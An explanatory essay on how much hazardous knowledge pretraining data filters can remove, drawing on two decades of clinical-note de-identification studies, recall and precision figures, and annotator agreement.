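# How much hazardous knowledge can pretraining data filters realistically remove?

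## What do the two kinds of filtering have in common?

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous text from a language model's training data before training starts. It aims to keep the model from learning hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. The practice is new, and the companies that use it have published little about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found no precise account of what any of them had removed or how they had checked the result.

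Hospitals have an older version of this problem, since someone has to remove whatever identifies the patient from a doctor's notes before outside researchers can read them. Programs have helped with that work since the 1990s, and researchers have measured what identifying information they miss. Those measurements can help in judging pretraining filters, but only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

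### Why developers delete text before training

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for a fairly small model. With that much text, a model has to learn more than grammar to keep improving its predictions. A model whose weights encode the melting point of iron predicts a metallurgy textbook better than one whose weights do not, so training stores facts in the weights too.

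Nobody picks those facts one at a time. A corpus consists largely of web pages, including scientific papers, and a paper on how a virus passes between animals gets in the same way as a recipe does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this breadth as the reason general-purpose models are useful, and adds that some types of training data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities. Filtering depends on that unevenness, because if hazardous knowledge were spread evenly through the corpus, a developer could not delete it without deleting the corpus.

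Developers take the danger seriously. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2025 Google DeepMind expected that a coming model might give novices serious help in causing harm, and Anthropic could not rule out that one of its own models would help people with basic scientific training work towards such weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for purposes including research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Associated Press).

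The more familiar safeguard is to leave the knowledge in the model and train it afterwards to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further without the developer seeing. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer of further training had consistently undone earlier protections of this kind. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this fragility as the reason for filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the work, argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses.

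The argument is good, but it covers only what the model carries in its weights. Even if a developer removes dangerous material from the corpus before training, the model can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it. The effect of filtering is also not necessarily permanent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because undoing it often takes far more computing than undoing later training. But it also reports that the effect did not necessarily last in protein models.

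Most leading laboratories now do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The procedure that O'Brien and colleagues built is one of the few that outsiders can inspect. They did not go after the most dangerous material itself. They removed proxy knowledge, less dangerous biology from a nearby field, which allowed them to be fairly open about their data and results. Their filter has two stages:

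- A blocklist of about 6,000 terms comes first. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus, and nobody looks at it again. About nine documents in ten pass this way.
- The rest go to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, among them biology papers that experts had sorted. It estimates how likely a document is to contain proxy knowledge, and the filter deletes every document that scores above a set threshold.

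In the strictest version the team dropped the classifier and deleted everything that the blocklist had caught.

### How hospitals take the patient out of the notes

Clinical free text is what doctors and nurses write in sentences, such as consultation notes, discharge letters and pathology reports. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, explain that researchers want it because it holds context that the coded fields of a record leave out, and in mental health some of the valuable information exists nowhere else. It also holds names, addresses and family circumstances. De-identification means removing the details that reveal whom a record is about. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, warn that de-identified text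 is often far from anonymous, since a reader may still be able to link it to a person.

United States law gives hospitals two ways to meet the standard. One relies on an expert's judgement that the remaining risk is very small. The other, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 categories, which appears in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a section of the continuously updated online version of the federal regulations. The hospital must remove these details for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

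1. names
2. places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postal code where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
3. all parts of dates except the year, and any age over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. social security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
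13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. internet protocol addresses
16. biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints
17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. The same duties apply to free text and to the labelled fields of a database, though labelled fields are much easier to de-identify. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio.

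Both fields need software because they have too much text to clean by hand. Meystre and colleagues cite a measurement of about 87 seconds to clean one note manually, so a million notes would take one full-time worker about twelve years. At the same pace, the more than 400 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take nearly 5,000 years. The two fields also use similar software. Most of the 18 systems that Meystre and colleagues reviewed relied on dictionaries and hand-written patterns, which are similar to a blocklist, while the newer ones learned from labelled examples, as the classifier does.

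The clinical field also has a habit of public testing. In 2006 the research project i2b2 set the first shared task, in which competing teams run their systems on the same notes. Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits (2007) describe how they prepared it in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification*. A program made a first pass over 889 discharge summaries, then three annotators reviewed every record in turn and discussed the tags they disagreed on. Their agreed answers became the reference labels, often called a gold standard. Seven teams developed their systems on 669 of the records, and the organisers scored them on the other 220. The organisers also replaced the real names with invented ones and deliberately gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases or treatments, because a word like "Huntington" can refer to either a disease or a person and a dictionary lookup can't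 determine which is meant.

More tasks followed in 2012, 2014 and 2016 (Heider and Meystre, 2024, *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*). For the 2014 task, Stubbs, Kotfila and Uzuner used several records per patient and labelled more kinds of detail than the law lists, because facts that are harmless in separate records can identify someone when combined (2015, *Automated systems for the de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives*).

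### How to score a filter

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. A filter flags 2,000 documents for removal, and 980 of those really are hazardous.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,020 | 97,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter removes, here 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Precision is the share of removed items that are hazardous, here 980 out of 2,000, or 49%. The 20 hazardous documents that the filter leaves in are called misses, or false negatives. Overall accuracy is useless here because hazardous documents are so rare. A filter that deleted nothing would classify 99% of this corpus correctly, slightly more than the filter in the table.

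A filter with low precision removes good text, and one with low recall leaves dangerous text in the data. Uzuner and colleagues note that people who de-identify records generally care more about recall, but their own evaluation weighted the two equally because there was no agreed way to trade one against the other.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An expert can estimate precision by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but has to read what it kept to find the misses, and in the table only one kept document in 4,900 is a miss. Reference labels solve this problem for a few hundred clinical notes. Nobody has labelled a whole pretraining corpus, so a developer has to estimate recall from a sample and hope that the sample resembles the rest. The number of misses also grows with the corpus. With the proportions in the table, filtering 400 million documents at the same 98%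 recall would leave 80,000 hazardous ones in place.

A recall figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted. Ford and colleagues point out that a tester can count missed identifiers or documents with at least one miss, and that the two results can differ widely. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports 28,867 labelled identifiers in the 1,304 records of the 2014 test collection, or about 22 per record. If a system missed 2% of them at random, roughly a third of the records would still contain at least one missed identifier. Real misses probably cluster, which would lower that share. Dates made up 43% of the labels and patients' names under 8%, so a system could do badly on names and still get a good overall score. Heider and Meystre score the categories separately for this reason.

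### The comparison in pairs

| Clinical notes | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|
| Identifier: a name or a record number | Hazardous passage: text that conveys hazardous knowledge outright |
| Indirect identifier: a detail that singles someone out only in combination with others | Component fact: ordinary science that becomes dangerous only in combination with other facts |
| Re-identification: someone works out whose record it is | Recovered capability: someone gets from a filtered model the help that the filter was there to prevent |
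| Annotator: marks the identifiers in a note | Domain expert: judges whether a document is hazardous |

Identifiers and hazardous passages are similar targets for filtering, but they are usually handled differently. A hospital blacks out the name in a note and keeps the rest, while a pretraining filter usually discards the whole document. Unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so this can remove too much good material, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns.

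A checklist can't list every indirect identifier. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University", and another who made the news by giving birth to an unusually large number of children at once. Ford and colleagues imagine a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Each of these details could lead an informed reader to one person, even without a name. Component facts should cause similar problems for a pretraining filter, and probably worse ones, because each may appear in an ordinary textbook that no developer would want to delete.

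Ford and colleagues define re-identification as working out who the person is, which takes more than spotting an identifier that the filter missed. Similarly, a hazardous document can survive filtering without making the model able to help an attacker. In both fields, recall measures only how much of the targeted text the filter misses, so someone has to find out separately how often a miss leads to harm.

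The parallel between annotators and domain experts is weaker. The three people who labelled the 2006 notes included undergraduate and graduate students and a professor. Most literate adults could learn to mark a telephone number, but deciding whether a virology paper would help an attacker requires knowledge of virology.

### Where the comparison may fail

A name is easier to define than a hazard. Whether "Huntington" is the patient or the disease may depend on context, but a person who reads the note can usually tell, and the law lists 17 concrete categories of identifiers before a catch-all. Developers have no such list for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues count "the inherently contextual nature of harmfulness" among the obstacles to filtering. The safeguards that Ortutay describes restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons, so the same page may help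 one reader develop a medicine and another make a weapon. If experts cannot agree on what counts as hazardous, the recall that filters achieve on clinical notes is closer to a best case for pretraining filters than to a forecast.

A pretraining filter may, however, be able to tolerate misses that a hospital could not. One leaked name may be enough to expose a patient, at least if it is full and uncommon; Ford and colleagues think that part of a name, or a date of birth, seldom suffices. A model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before its weights encode it reliably, and a single paragraph among hundreds of billions of tokens barely changes them. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Misses may also be similar to one another. A blocklist that lacks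 one crucial term can let through every document that depends on it, so the model is still trained on the same material repeatedly.

The harms differ in scale too. Re-identification hurts the person it exposes, and Ford and colleagues observe that an intruder who searches for unusual details can target only one individual at a time. Someone who gained real help towards a biological weapon could harm very many people at once, so a miss rate that is acceptable for a hospital may be far too high for a model. Mistakes are also harder to reverse once a developer has released a model's weights for public download, because nobody can recall the copies. The keepers of the 2016 collection of psychiatric notes were able to withdraw it from circulation when it raised privacy concerns, and the 2006 and 2014 collections still go only to researchers who accept a data use agreement.

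## How much identifying information do clinical systems find?

Good clinical systems find roughly 95% to 99% of the identifiers that annotators labelled when the notes resemble those the systems were developed on. The leading teams had already reached that range in 2006. Most progress since then has been on unusual identifiers and unfamiliar notes, where recall used to be very poor and is sometimes still below 70%.

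### Rules and trained models before 2025

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes a rule-based program, now often called deid, for nursing notes from intensive care. The program looked up each word in lists of names, towns and hospitals, and matched number patterns such as dates and telephone numbers. It also checked neighbouring words, so an uncommon word after "Mr." counted as a name even if no list contained it. On the 2,434 notes used to tune it, the program found 96.7% of the 1,779 labelled identifiers, and about a quarter of what it removed was not identifying information.

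That score overstates the program's performance, because the team had spent months adjusting the program to those same notes. For a fairer test, 14 reviewers read 1,836 new notes and looked only for identifiers the program had missed. They found about 27 per 100,000 words. At the rate in the first collection, that much text would contain about 474 identifiers, so the team estimated recall at 94.3%. Clinicians working alone by hand had averaged 81%. Neamatullah and colleagues still advised against openly publishing notes cleaned this way.

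The discharge summaries of the 2006 i2b2 task are tidier than nursing notes. According to Neamatullah and colleagues, two of the leading systems reached recall of 96% to 98% with precision of 98% to 99%. Both combined hand-written rules with statistical models trained on labelled examples. *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) gives a best F1 score of 0.977 for the 2014 task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a system with that score has recall of at least 95.5%. Established systems did worse on the psychiatric notes of the 2016 task.

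Philter, which Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) presented in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, went back to rules and dictionaries. Its developers scored it on the 2014 notes after dropping the labels that Safe Harbor does not require. Moore and colleagues kept those labels when they ran Philter and several other published programs on six collections of notes, and every program scored lower than its developers had reported. The collections label names more consistently than any other category. Philter found 90% of names in the 2014 notes but only 56% in radiology reports from a Toronto children's hospital.

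So recall figures from different papers are hard to compare, and a trend line drawn through them would mean little. The better evidence comes from running old and new tools on the same notes with the same scoring. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, did this with half of the 2008 nursing notes, which contain 889 identifiers under the Safe Harbor rules:

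| Tool | Identifiers found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model combined with a trained recogniser and patterns (2026) | 98.9% | 54% |
| deid with its local word lists (2008) | 97.3% | 73% |
| Philter (2020) | 91.5% | 7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, default settings | 32.9% | 59% |

Burkin's combination missed 10 identifiers and deid missed 24. With so few misses, the difference could be chance, because the 95% interval for the gap in recall starts at zero. Deid also has an advantage on these notes, since its default word lists come from them. With that advantage, the eighteen-year-old program is nearly as good as a current language model.

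### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The newer approach gives a general language model a note and a written instruction (a prompt) to mark or replace the identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared several such models with purpose-made software on 3,650 records from a British hospital group. Microsoft's commercial de-identification service did best overall, with 95.0% recall. GPT-4 reached 92.4% after seeing ten worked examples.

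The most detailed recent test is *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026), from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. (PHI is protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient data.) The team drew 100 notes at random from the children's cancer service, and three trained annotators labelled 5,322 identifiers in them. The team then asked eight language models to replace identifiers in the 18 Safe Harbor categories with placeholders and leave the rest of each note unchanged. An identifier counted as found if its text no longer appeared in the output. None of the systems was trained on these notes.

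| System | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Language model | 98.3% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Language model | 96.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 96.0% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 93.1% | 88% |
| OpenMed PII | Trained recogniser | 80.1% | 69% |
| spaCy with patterns | General recogniser and rules | 77.3% | 34% |
| Stanford TiDE | Purpose-built clinical system | 75.9% | 80% |
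| Patterns alone | Rules | 57.4% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall and precision. DeepSeek V3.2 found more identifiers but made over three times as many wrong removals. The smallest language model, GPT-oss-20B, often cut its output short and scored below TiDE.

Part of the 20-point gap between Sonnet and TiDE comes from the test conditions. TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers, but the team withheld it so that every system worked from the note alone. The choice of notes mattered even more. On a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which another group had prepared with TiDE in mind, TiDE found 97.6% of the identifiers without its list, more than any of the language models. Those notes consist mostly of standard items such as names and dates, while the cancer notes are full of local shorthand.

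### What an average hides

In the Texas cancer notes, 72% of the labelled identifiers were dates and 22% were names. Places and "other unique identifiers", the categories with most of the local shorthand, together made up 3.7%. A system could miss every item in those two categories and still reach 96.3% recall.

TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of telephone numbers and 16% of the other unique identifiers. The best language models found 50% to 78% of the other unique identifiers and 69% to 99% of the places. Typical misses included "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation, and "Mark Wallace Tower", one of its buildings. A model given only the Safe Harbor list has little basis for flagging "TCH" as identifying, because it looks like any other clinical abbreviation.

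Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers of this kind. Palacios and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt that named four types of them, with examples, and Sonnet found 48 of the 61. Its recall on other unique identifiers rose from 55% to 79%, but overall recall rose only from 95.8% to 97.5% because the category is small. Precision fell from 88% to 81%. The team had derived the four types from errors on these same notes, so the gain in recall would probably be smaller on new notes.

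The same unevenness appears elsewhere:

- Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, tested four language models on 1,381 notes from Stanford, which they had chosen for variety. One model found 97% of the dates, but none found more than 66% of the locations.
- A Greek system, described in *Morpheus* (2026), removed 93.4% of 2,977 indirect identifiers, which left 196 in the text.
- Outside medicine, Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, measured recall from 61% to 100% depending on the type of identifier. Addresses, telephone numbers and dates were the easy ones.

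Clinical systems easily find categories of identifying information that have a fixed format or appear thousands of times in the training data. They struggle with categories that are rare or depend on knowledge the text does not supply. A single recall figure for a pretraining filter can be misleading for the same reason. If most of the hazardous documents in a test set are of a familiar kind, the figure will mainly describe that kind, and the filter could miss nearly all of the rare documents that matter most.

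### What happens at another hospital

Burkin cites an alarming case in which a model trained on the i2b2 notes found 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. These figures match those of Moore and colleagues, who measured 38.6% for RoBERTa, a neural model, after training on the 2014 notes, and 96.9% for each of two dictionary programs, deid and PyDeID. But the test favored the dictionary programs, because both had been developed on notes from the same Boston hospital.

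The dictionary programs also found fewer names in notes from other sources. In the Toronto radiology reports, the two programs found 50% and 57% of the names, while RoBERTa found 14%. In the 2006 task's notes, the organisers had planted invented names that no dictionary would contain, such as "Bell Nexbeathefarst". There the dictionary programs found 39% and 47% of the names, and RoBERTa found 63%.

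A trained model can still do well on records from a different source. A different RoBERTa model, also trained on the 2014 notes, found 98% of names in the British records that Kuo and colleagues used, and Burkin measured its recall at 87% across all identifiers in half of the Boston nursing notes. Moore and colleagues suggest that their own model may have failed because it learned to rely on where names appear. In the 2014 notes, most names are near the top of the document, close to a record number, whereas in nursing notes and radiology reports they can appear anywhere.

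Other teams have measured the same loss, though its size varies widely. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, 2026) trained models on referral letters from Alberta and tested them on American discharge summaries.

| Model and what it had to find | Recall on familiar notes | Recall on unfamiliar notes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, names (Moore and colleagues) | 72% | 14% |
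| Small model trained on Stanford notes, hospital names (Posada and colleagues) | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen-7B, all identifiers (Zambare and colleagues) | 90% | 64% |
| Llama-8B, all identifiers (Zambare and colleagues) | 97% | 85% |
| BERT, all identifiers (Zambare and colleagues) | 99% | 98% |

Qwen's drop may partly reflect its small training set, which was four-fifths of the Alberta collection's 204 letters. However, BERT was trained on the same letters and its performance barely dropped. Llama-70B, a much larger model, was given a prompt with an example instead of further training. It stayed at 97% to 98% on both kinds of note, but it also removed a lot of harmless text.

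Local knowledge can recover much of the loss. When Neamatullah and colleagues removed deid's lists of local towns, hospitals, patients and staff, its recall on locations dropped from 97% to 37%. Its recall on names hardly changed, because deid can usually recognize a name from a title or a word like "daughter" nearby. In a test by Kuo and colleagues, a tool called AnonCAT at first found only 24% of telephone numbers, because the hospital's internal extensions had an unfamiliar format. After training on local examples, it found 99%, but its recall on names fell from 98% to 79%, a drop that a hospital checking only telephone numbers would have missed. The new training may have overwritten some of the old.

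Variety in the training data also helps. Zambare and colleagues filled notes with invented names, addresses and telephone numbers from five other language backgrounds. BERT trained on American identifiers found 75% to 83% of them. When the team trained it on several backgrounds, always leaving out the one they would test, it found 98% to 99.7%.

The figures from unfamiliar notes are probably more relevant to pretraining filters. A hospital can tune its system to its own notes and then use it on similar text, but a pretraining corpus has far too many sources for a developer to label a sample from each. The Alberta result gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that a filter trained on varied material may do better on unfamiliar sources than one trained on a large but uniform set.

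### Does another pass catch what the first one missed?

In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025) trained a small recogniser on more than 15,000 documents from the University of Debrecen. One pass left 147 of the 12,472 identifiers in the test set (1.18%), and a second pass with the same model over the cleaned output reduced that to 41 (0.33%).

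Running the model a second time takes little extra effort, and it removed 72% of the identifiers that the first pass had missed. This is a useful gain, but the first pass had caught 98.8% of all identifiers, and at that rate the second would have left only about two instead of 41. The identifiers it had to find were harder than average, and most of the final 41 were fragments such as a lone forename. Berzi and colleagues attribute the gain from the second pass to spelling and grammatical mistakes in the notes. All the documents came from one university's hospitals, and software produced the first draft of the test labels, so the true number left could be somewhat higher.

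Repetition helped the Texas team less. They tried 14 arrangements with several model calls per note, including a second reading, an auditor that checked the first model's work, and votes among models. None beat the combined score of a single pass with a good prompt. Palacios and colleagues think this is because the note already contains all the available context, so a second reading adds no information. For example, rereading the note will not help a model that lacks the information that "TCH" is a hospital.

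A second pass can make the results worse. Burkin asked a language model to confirm or reject identifiers it had just found, and it rejected so many real ones that recall fell from about 96% to 71%.

Combining different kinds of detector finds more identifiers. On the half of the nursing notes that Burkin used for tuning, the language model alone found 95.6% of the identifiers and a trained recogniser alone found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mainly because the recogniser added place names. Both missed the remaining 1.3%, about twice the 0.6% (4.4% of 13%) expected if their misses were independent. Moore and colleagues likewise merged RoBERTa with PyDeID and got recall between 88% and 99% on their six collections. In both studies the combination also removed more harmless text, because it included the false alarms of both detectors.

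### From identifiers to whole notes

For a hospital, the important measure is the share of notes with no identifiers left, which depends on how many identifiers each note originally contained.

The 5,322 identifiers in the Texas test came from 97 notes, as three of the 100 had none, which makes about 55 per note. Suppose that a system finds each identifier with probability *r*, and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance that a note with *n* identifiers comes out fully clean is then *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *r*ⁿ. For *n* = 55:

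| Recall per identifier | Notes with no miss |
|---|---|
| 96% | 11% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 99.8% | 90% |

To remove every identifier from nine notes in ten, a system would have to miss no more than about one identifier in 500. Short notes are far easier to clean completely. The nursing notes in the 2008 study averaged about 120 words and, before the team added extra test cases, fewer than one identifier each. The study's reviewers found at most 90 misses in the 1,836 fresh notes, so at least 95% of those notes were clean, even though recall per identifier was lower than Sonnet's. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* gives results per document. In its test on British reports of drug side effects, 13 of the 71 reports that contained names still showed at least part of one after redaction.

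The independence assumption is too pessimistic for the Texas notes. Under that assumption, DeepSeek V3.2, with 98.3% recall, would have left 39% of them clean. It actually left about 60% clean, and no model got above 65%.

Some of the difference arises because notes vary in length. If one note has 10 identifiers and another has 100, the average is 55. At 98% recall, the short note has an 82% chance of being clean and the long one 13%. Those chances average 47%, well above the 33% in the table. The rest of the difference probably arises because misses cluster in the same notes. If a note mentions "TCH" eight times and the model does not recognise it, that note has eight misses with the same cause. DeepSeek's recall implies about 90 misses, which fell in roughly 40 notes. Palacios and colleagues describe the same pattern, with most notes coming out nearly perfect and a few that had many local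 identifiers coming out badly.

When missed identifiers cluster in the same notes, the hospital ends up with more clean notes, though this doesn't help the patients whose notes contain the clusters. For a pretraining filter that discards whole documents, clustered misses have the opposite effect and let more hazardous documents through. A hospital needs to find every identifier in a note, while such a filter may need to recognise only one hazardous passage to remove the document. If a document has five such passages and the filter has an independent 60% chance of recognising each, it catches at least one of them 99% of the time. But if all five use a term that the filter doesn't recognise, it misses them all and the document stays.

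### Is there a ceiling?

Overall recall has barely changed in twenty years. Leading systems found 96% to 98% of identifying information in 2006, and the best language models found about the same share in Texas in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the technology has hit a limit a few points short of perfect recall.

The evidence fits slow and uneven improvement better than a fixed limit. The Texas notes are harder than the discharge summaries of 2006, and nobody had tuned the models to them. Recall on the "other unique identifiers" category rose from 16% with a purpose-built system to 55% with Sonnet and then to 79% with a better prompt, though this category hardly affects the average. The four best language models on the Texas notes shared only about a fifth of their misses, so another model would have caught many of the items that any one of them missed. Still, no system has found every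 identifier in a large set of real notes without also deleting much harmless text, and errors in the reference labels make it hard to tell 99% recall from 100%.

The remaining misses have several causes, and more computing power would fix only some of them. Dictionaries miss misspelled names, and trained models sometimes do too. Fragments such as initials, lone forenames and partial dates contain very little information that a system can use; ambiguous partial dates were prominent among the identifiers that all four Texas models missed. Some ordinary identifiers appear without the usual clues. *ClinFly*, a French tool, found 443 of 449 identifiers in 50 reports, missing three place names, such as "Paris", and three mothers' maiden names.

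Local identifiers are different because the problem is often that the instructions don't mention them. The models could recognise most of them once told that they counted. But instructions can only cover categories that somebody has already noticed, which is a serious restriction for developers who have no agreed list of hazardous knowledge to start from.

Some indirect identifiers are on no checklist. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note with a sentence about a tornado blowing away the patient's trailer the night before Christmas. A program could find every identifier on its list and still leave that sentence in place.

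## Do experts agree on what should be removed?

Every recall figure for a clinical system compares its output with human labels, and people miss things too. In patient records, they miss identifiers mostly through inattention, since trained readers nearly always agree that something is an identifier once one of them points it out. Judging whether a biology paper is dangerous is harder, and in the best-known case the experts split 12 to 6.

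### How much does one reader miss?

To test their program, Neamatullah and colleagues needed a complete list of the identifiers in their 2,434 nursing notes. Three clinicians labelled the notes independently. A deliberately oversensitive program then looked for anything they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. The team could then compare the first three clinicians' labels with the final list. When the results of two or three clinicians are combined, an identifier counts as found if any of them marked it.

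| Readers | Average recall | Range | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 63% to 94% | 98% |
| Two | 94% | 89% to 98% | 97% |
| Three | 98% | 98% to 99% | 97% |

The least careful clinician missed more than a third of the identifiers. If the clinicians' oversights had been unrelated, two clinicians together would have missed no more than 3.6% (19% of 19%), and three no more than 0.7%. They missed about 6% and 2%, so some identifiers were hard for everyone to spot. Even the 98% is probably slightly too high, because the final list omits any identifier that all the clinicians and the program overlooked.

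The program's recall on fresh notes, which the team estimated at 94.3%, may need a similar correction. Fourteen reviewers searched for its misses, but each took about 130 notes, so in effect one person read each note. The team offered a reward to whoever found the most misses. If the reviewers still overlooked 19% of them, the program's recall was about 93%.

Adding annotators catches more identifiers, but the cost of each additional identifier rises quickly. When four annotators independently labelled 100 family-practice notes, each alone found 90% to 98% of the identifiers, and teams of three found at least 99.8%. The median cost per identifier was 71 cents with one annotator, but $377 for those that only a fourth annotator found. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which covers 2,100 Australian pathology reports, favours two annotators as a balance of cost and quality,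 and reports that they were most efficient working one after the other.

A hospital can reasonably stop at two readers, but a developer testing a filter for hazardous knowledge might want more, since $377 is very little to pay to find a document that could contribute to mass harm. Paying for more readers only makes sense, though, if they are all looking for the same thing.

### What agreement depends on

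Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators by treating one's labels as the reference and scoring the other's against them. The F1 score is the same whichever annotator is the reference. Researchers can also score each annotator against the final, corrected labels.

Neither measure works for the 2006 i2b2 collection, because Uzuner and colleagues' annotators agreed on a single set of labels and left no independent ones to compare. For the 2014 collection, Stubbs and Uzuner had two people annotate each record before arbitration, and the annotators averaged 0.927 against the final labels. Kolditz, Lohr and colleagues give 0.91 for the psychiatric notes of the 2016 task in *Annotating German Clinical Documents for De-Identification*.

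| Collection | Who was compared | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| i2b2, 2014 | Annotators with the final labels | 0.927 |
| Psychiatric notes, 2016 | Annotators with the final labels | 0.91 |
| German hospital letters (Kolditz and colleagues) | Annotators with one another | 0.97 |
| British hospital records (Kuo and colleagues) | Annotators with one another | 0.977 |

These figures are high. Kuo and colleagues looked at every discrepancy between their clinicians and found that in each case one of them had not noticed a word, and nobody disputed that the word was identifying.

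In an early round of the German team's work, four medical students labelled the same 25 documents and reached an agreement of 0.87, counting whole identifiers. Kolditz and colleagues then added examples to the guidelines and created a new category for typists' initials, which some annotators had been marking as codes and others as people. Agreement rose to 0.92 and, in the final round, to 0.96. Some of the first increase may have come from showing annotators their own earlier labels on half of the documents, although agreement also improved on the new ones.

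Even in the final round, agreement was 1.00 for ages and 0.98 for dates, but only 0.28 for "Other". Annotators used this category, the one most like "hazardous", for anything they considered confidential that fitted no other category. Kolditz and colleagues warn that the sample contained too few of these items for a reliable figure, but they were not surprised by the low agreement, because annotators had to make a subjective judgement.

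Agreement within a team can also hide differences between teams' rules. According to Uzuner and colleagues, many institutions treat the names of doctors and hospitals as identifying under the law's catch-all category. Neamatullah and colleagues labelled clinicians' names but did not think the law required this, and about 36% of their labels were extras of this sort. They could not classify three other items, including a hospital policy number. When Posada and colleagues tested models on the 2014 i2b2 notes, recall on ages was close to zero for every model, including one that had found 78% of the ages in their own Stanford notes. They attribute this to different definitions of the category in the two collections.

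### An audit of the Texas labels

The labels in the Texas cancer notes turned out to be incomplete. Three clinical annotators had made them after training on local identifiers and the 18 legal categories. The annotators resolved their doubts with a cancer specialist and regulatory staff, so Palacios and colleagues had no independent labels to compare and did not calculate an agreement statistic.

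The team noticed the gaps while testing combinations of several models. The models kept removing hospital abbreviations, building names and operating-room codes that were not in the labels, and the scoring counted all 414 removals as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them in context and judged all 49 to be real identifiers.

Those 49 were not a random sample of the 414. They came from the ten notes where the models and the labels differed most, and they covered only 22 different terms. A random sample of 49 with the same result would show with 95% confidence that at least 94% of the 414 were real. This review shows that the labels had real gaps, but not how many of the other 365 removals were correct.

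The annotators applied the rule about local identifiers inconsistently. Sonnet missed 38 hospital abbreviations that were marked in the original labels, so the annotators must have marked such abbreviations in some places and not in others. Perhaps they had stopped noticing abbreviations like "TCH" because they saw them all day.

The team then marked the 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which raised the number of labelled identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. Against the corrected labels, Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7% with the ordinary prompt, but was 98.0% with the longer prompt that named the local types. The longer prompt therefore raised recall by 13 points on these ten notes, compared with less than two points on the original labels for all 100 notes. The faulty labels had hidden most of its benefit.

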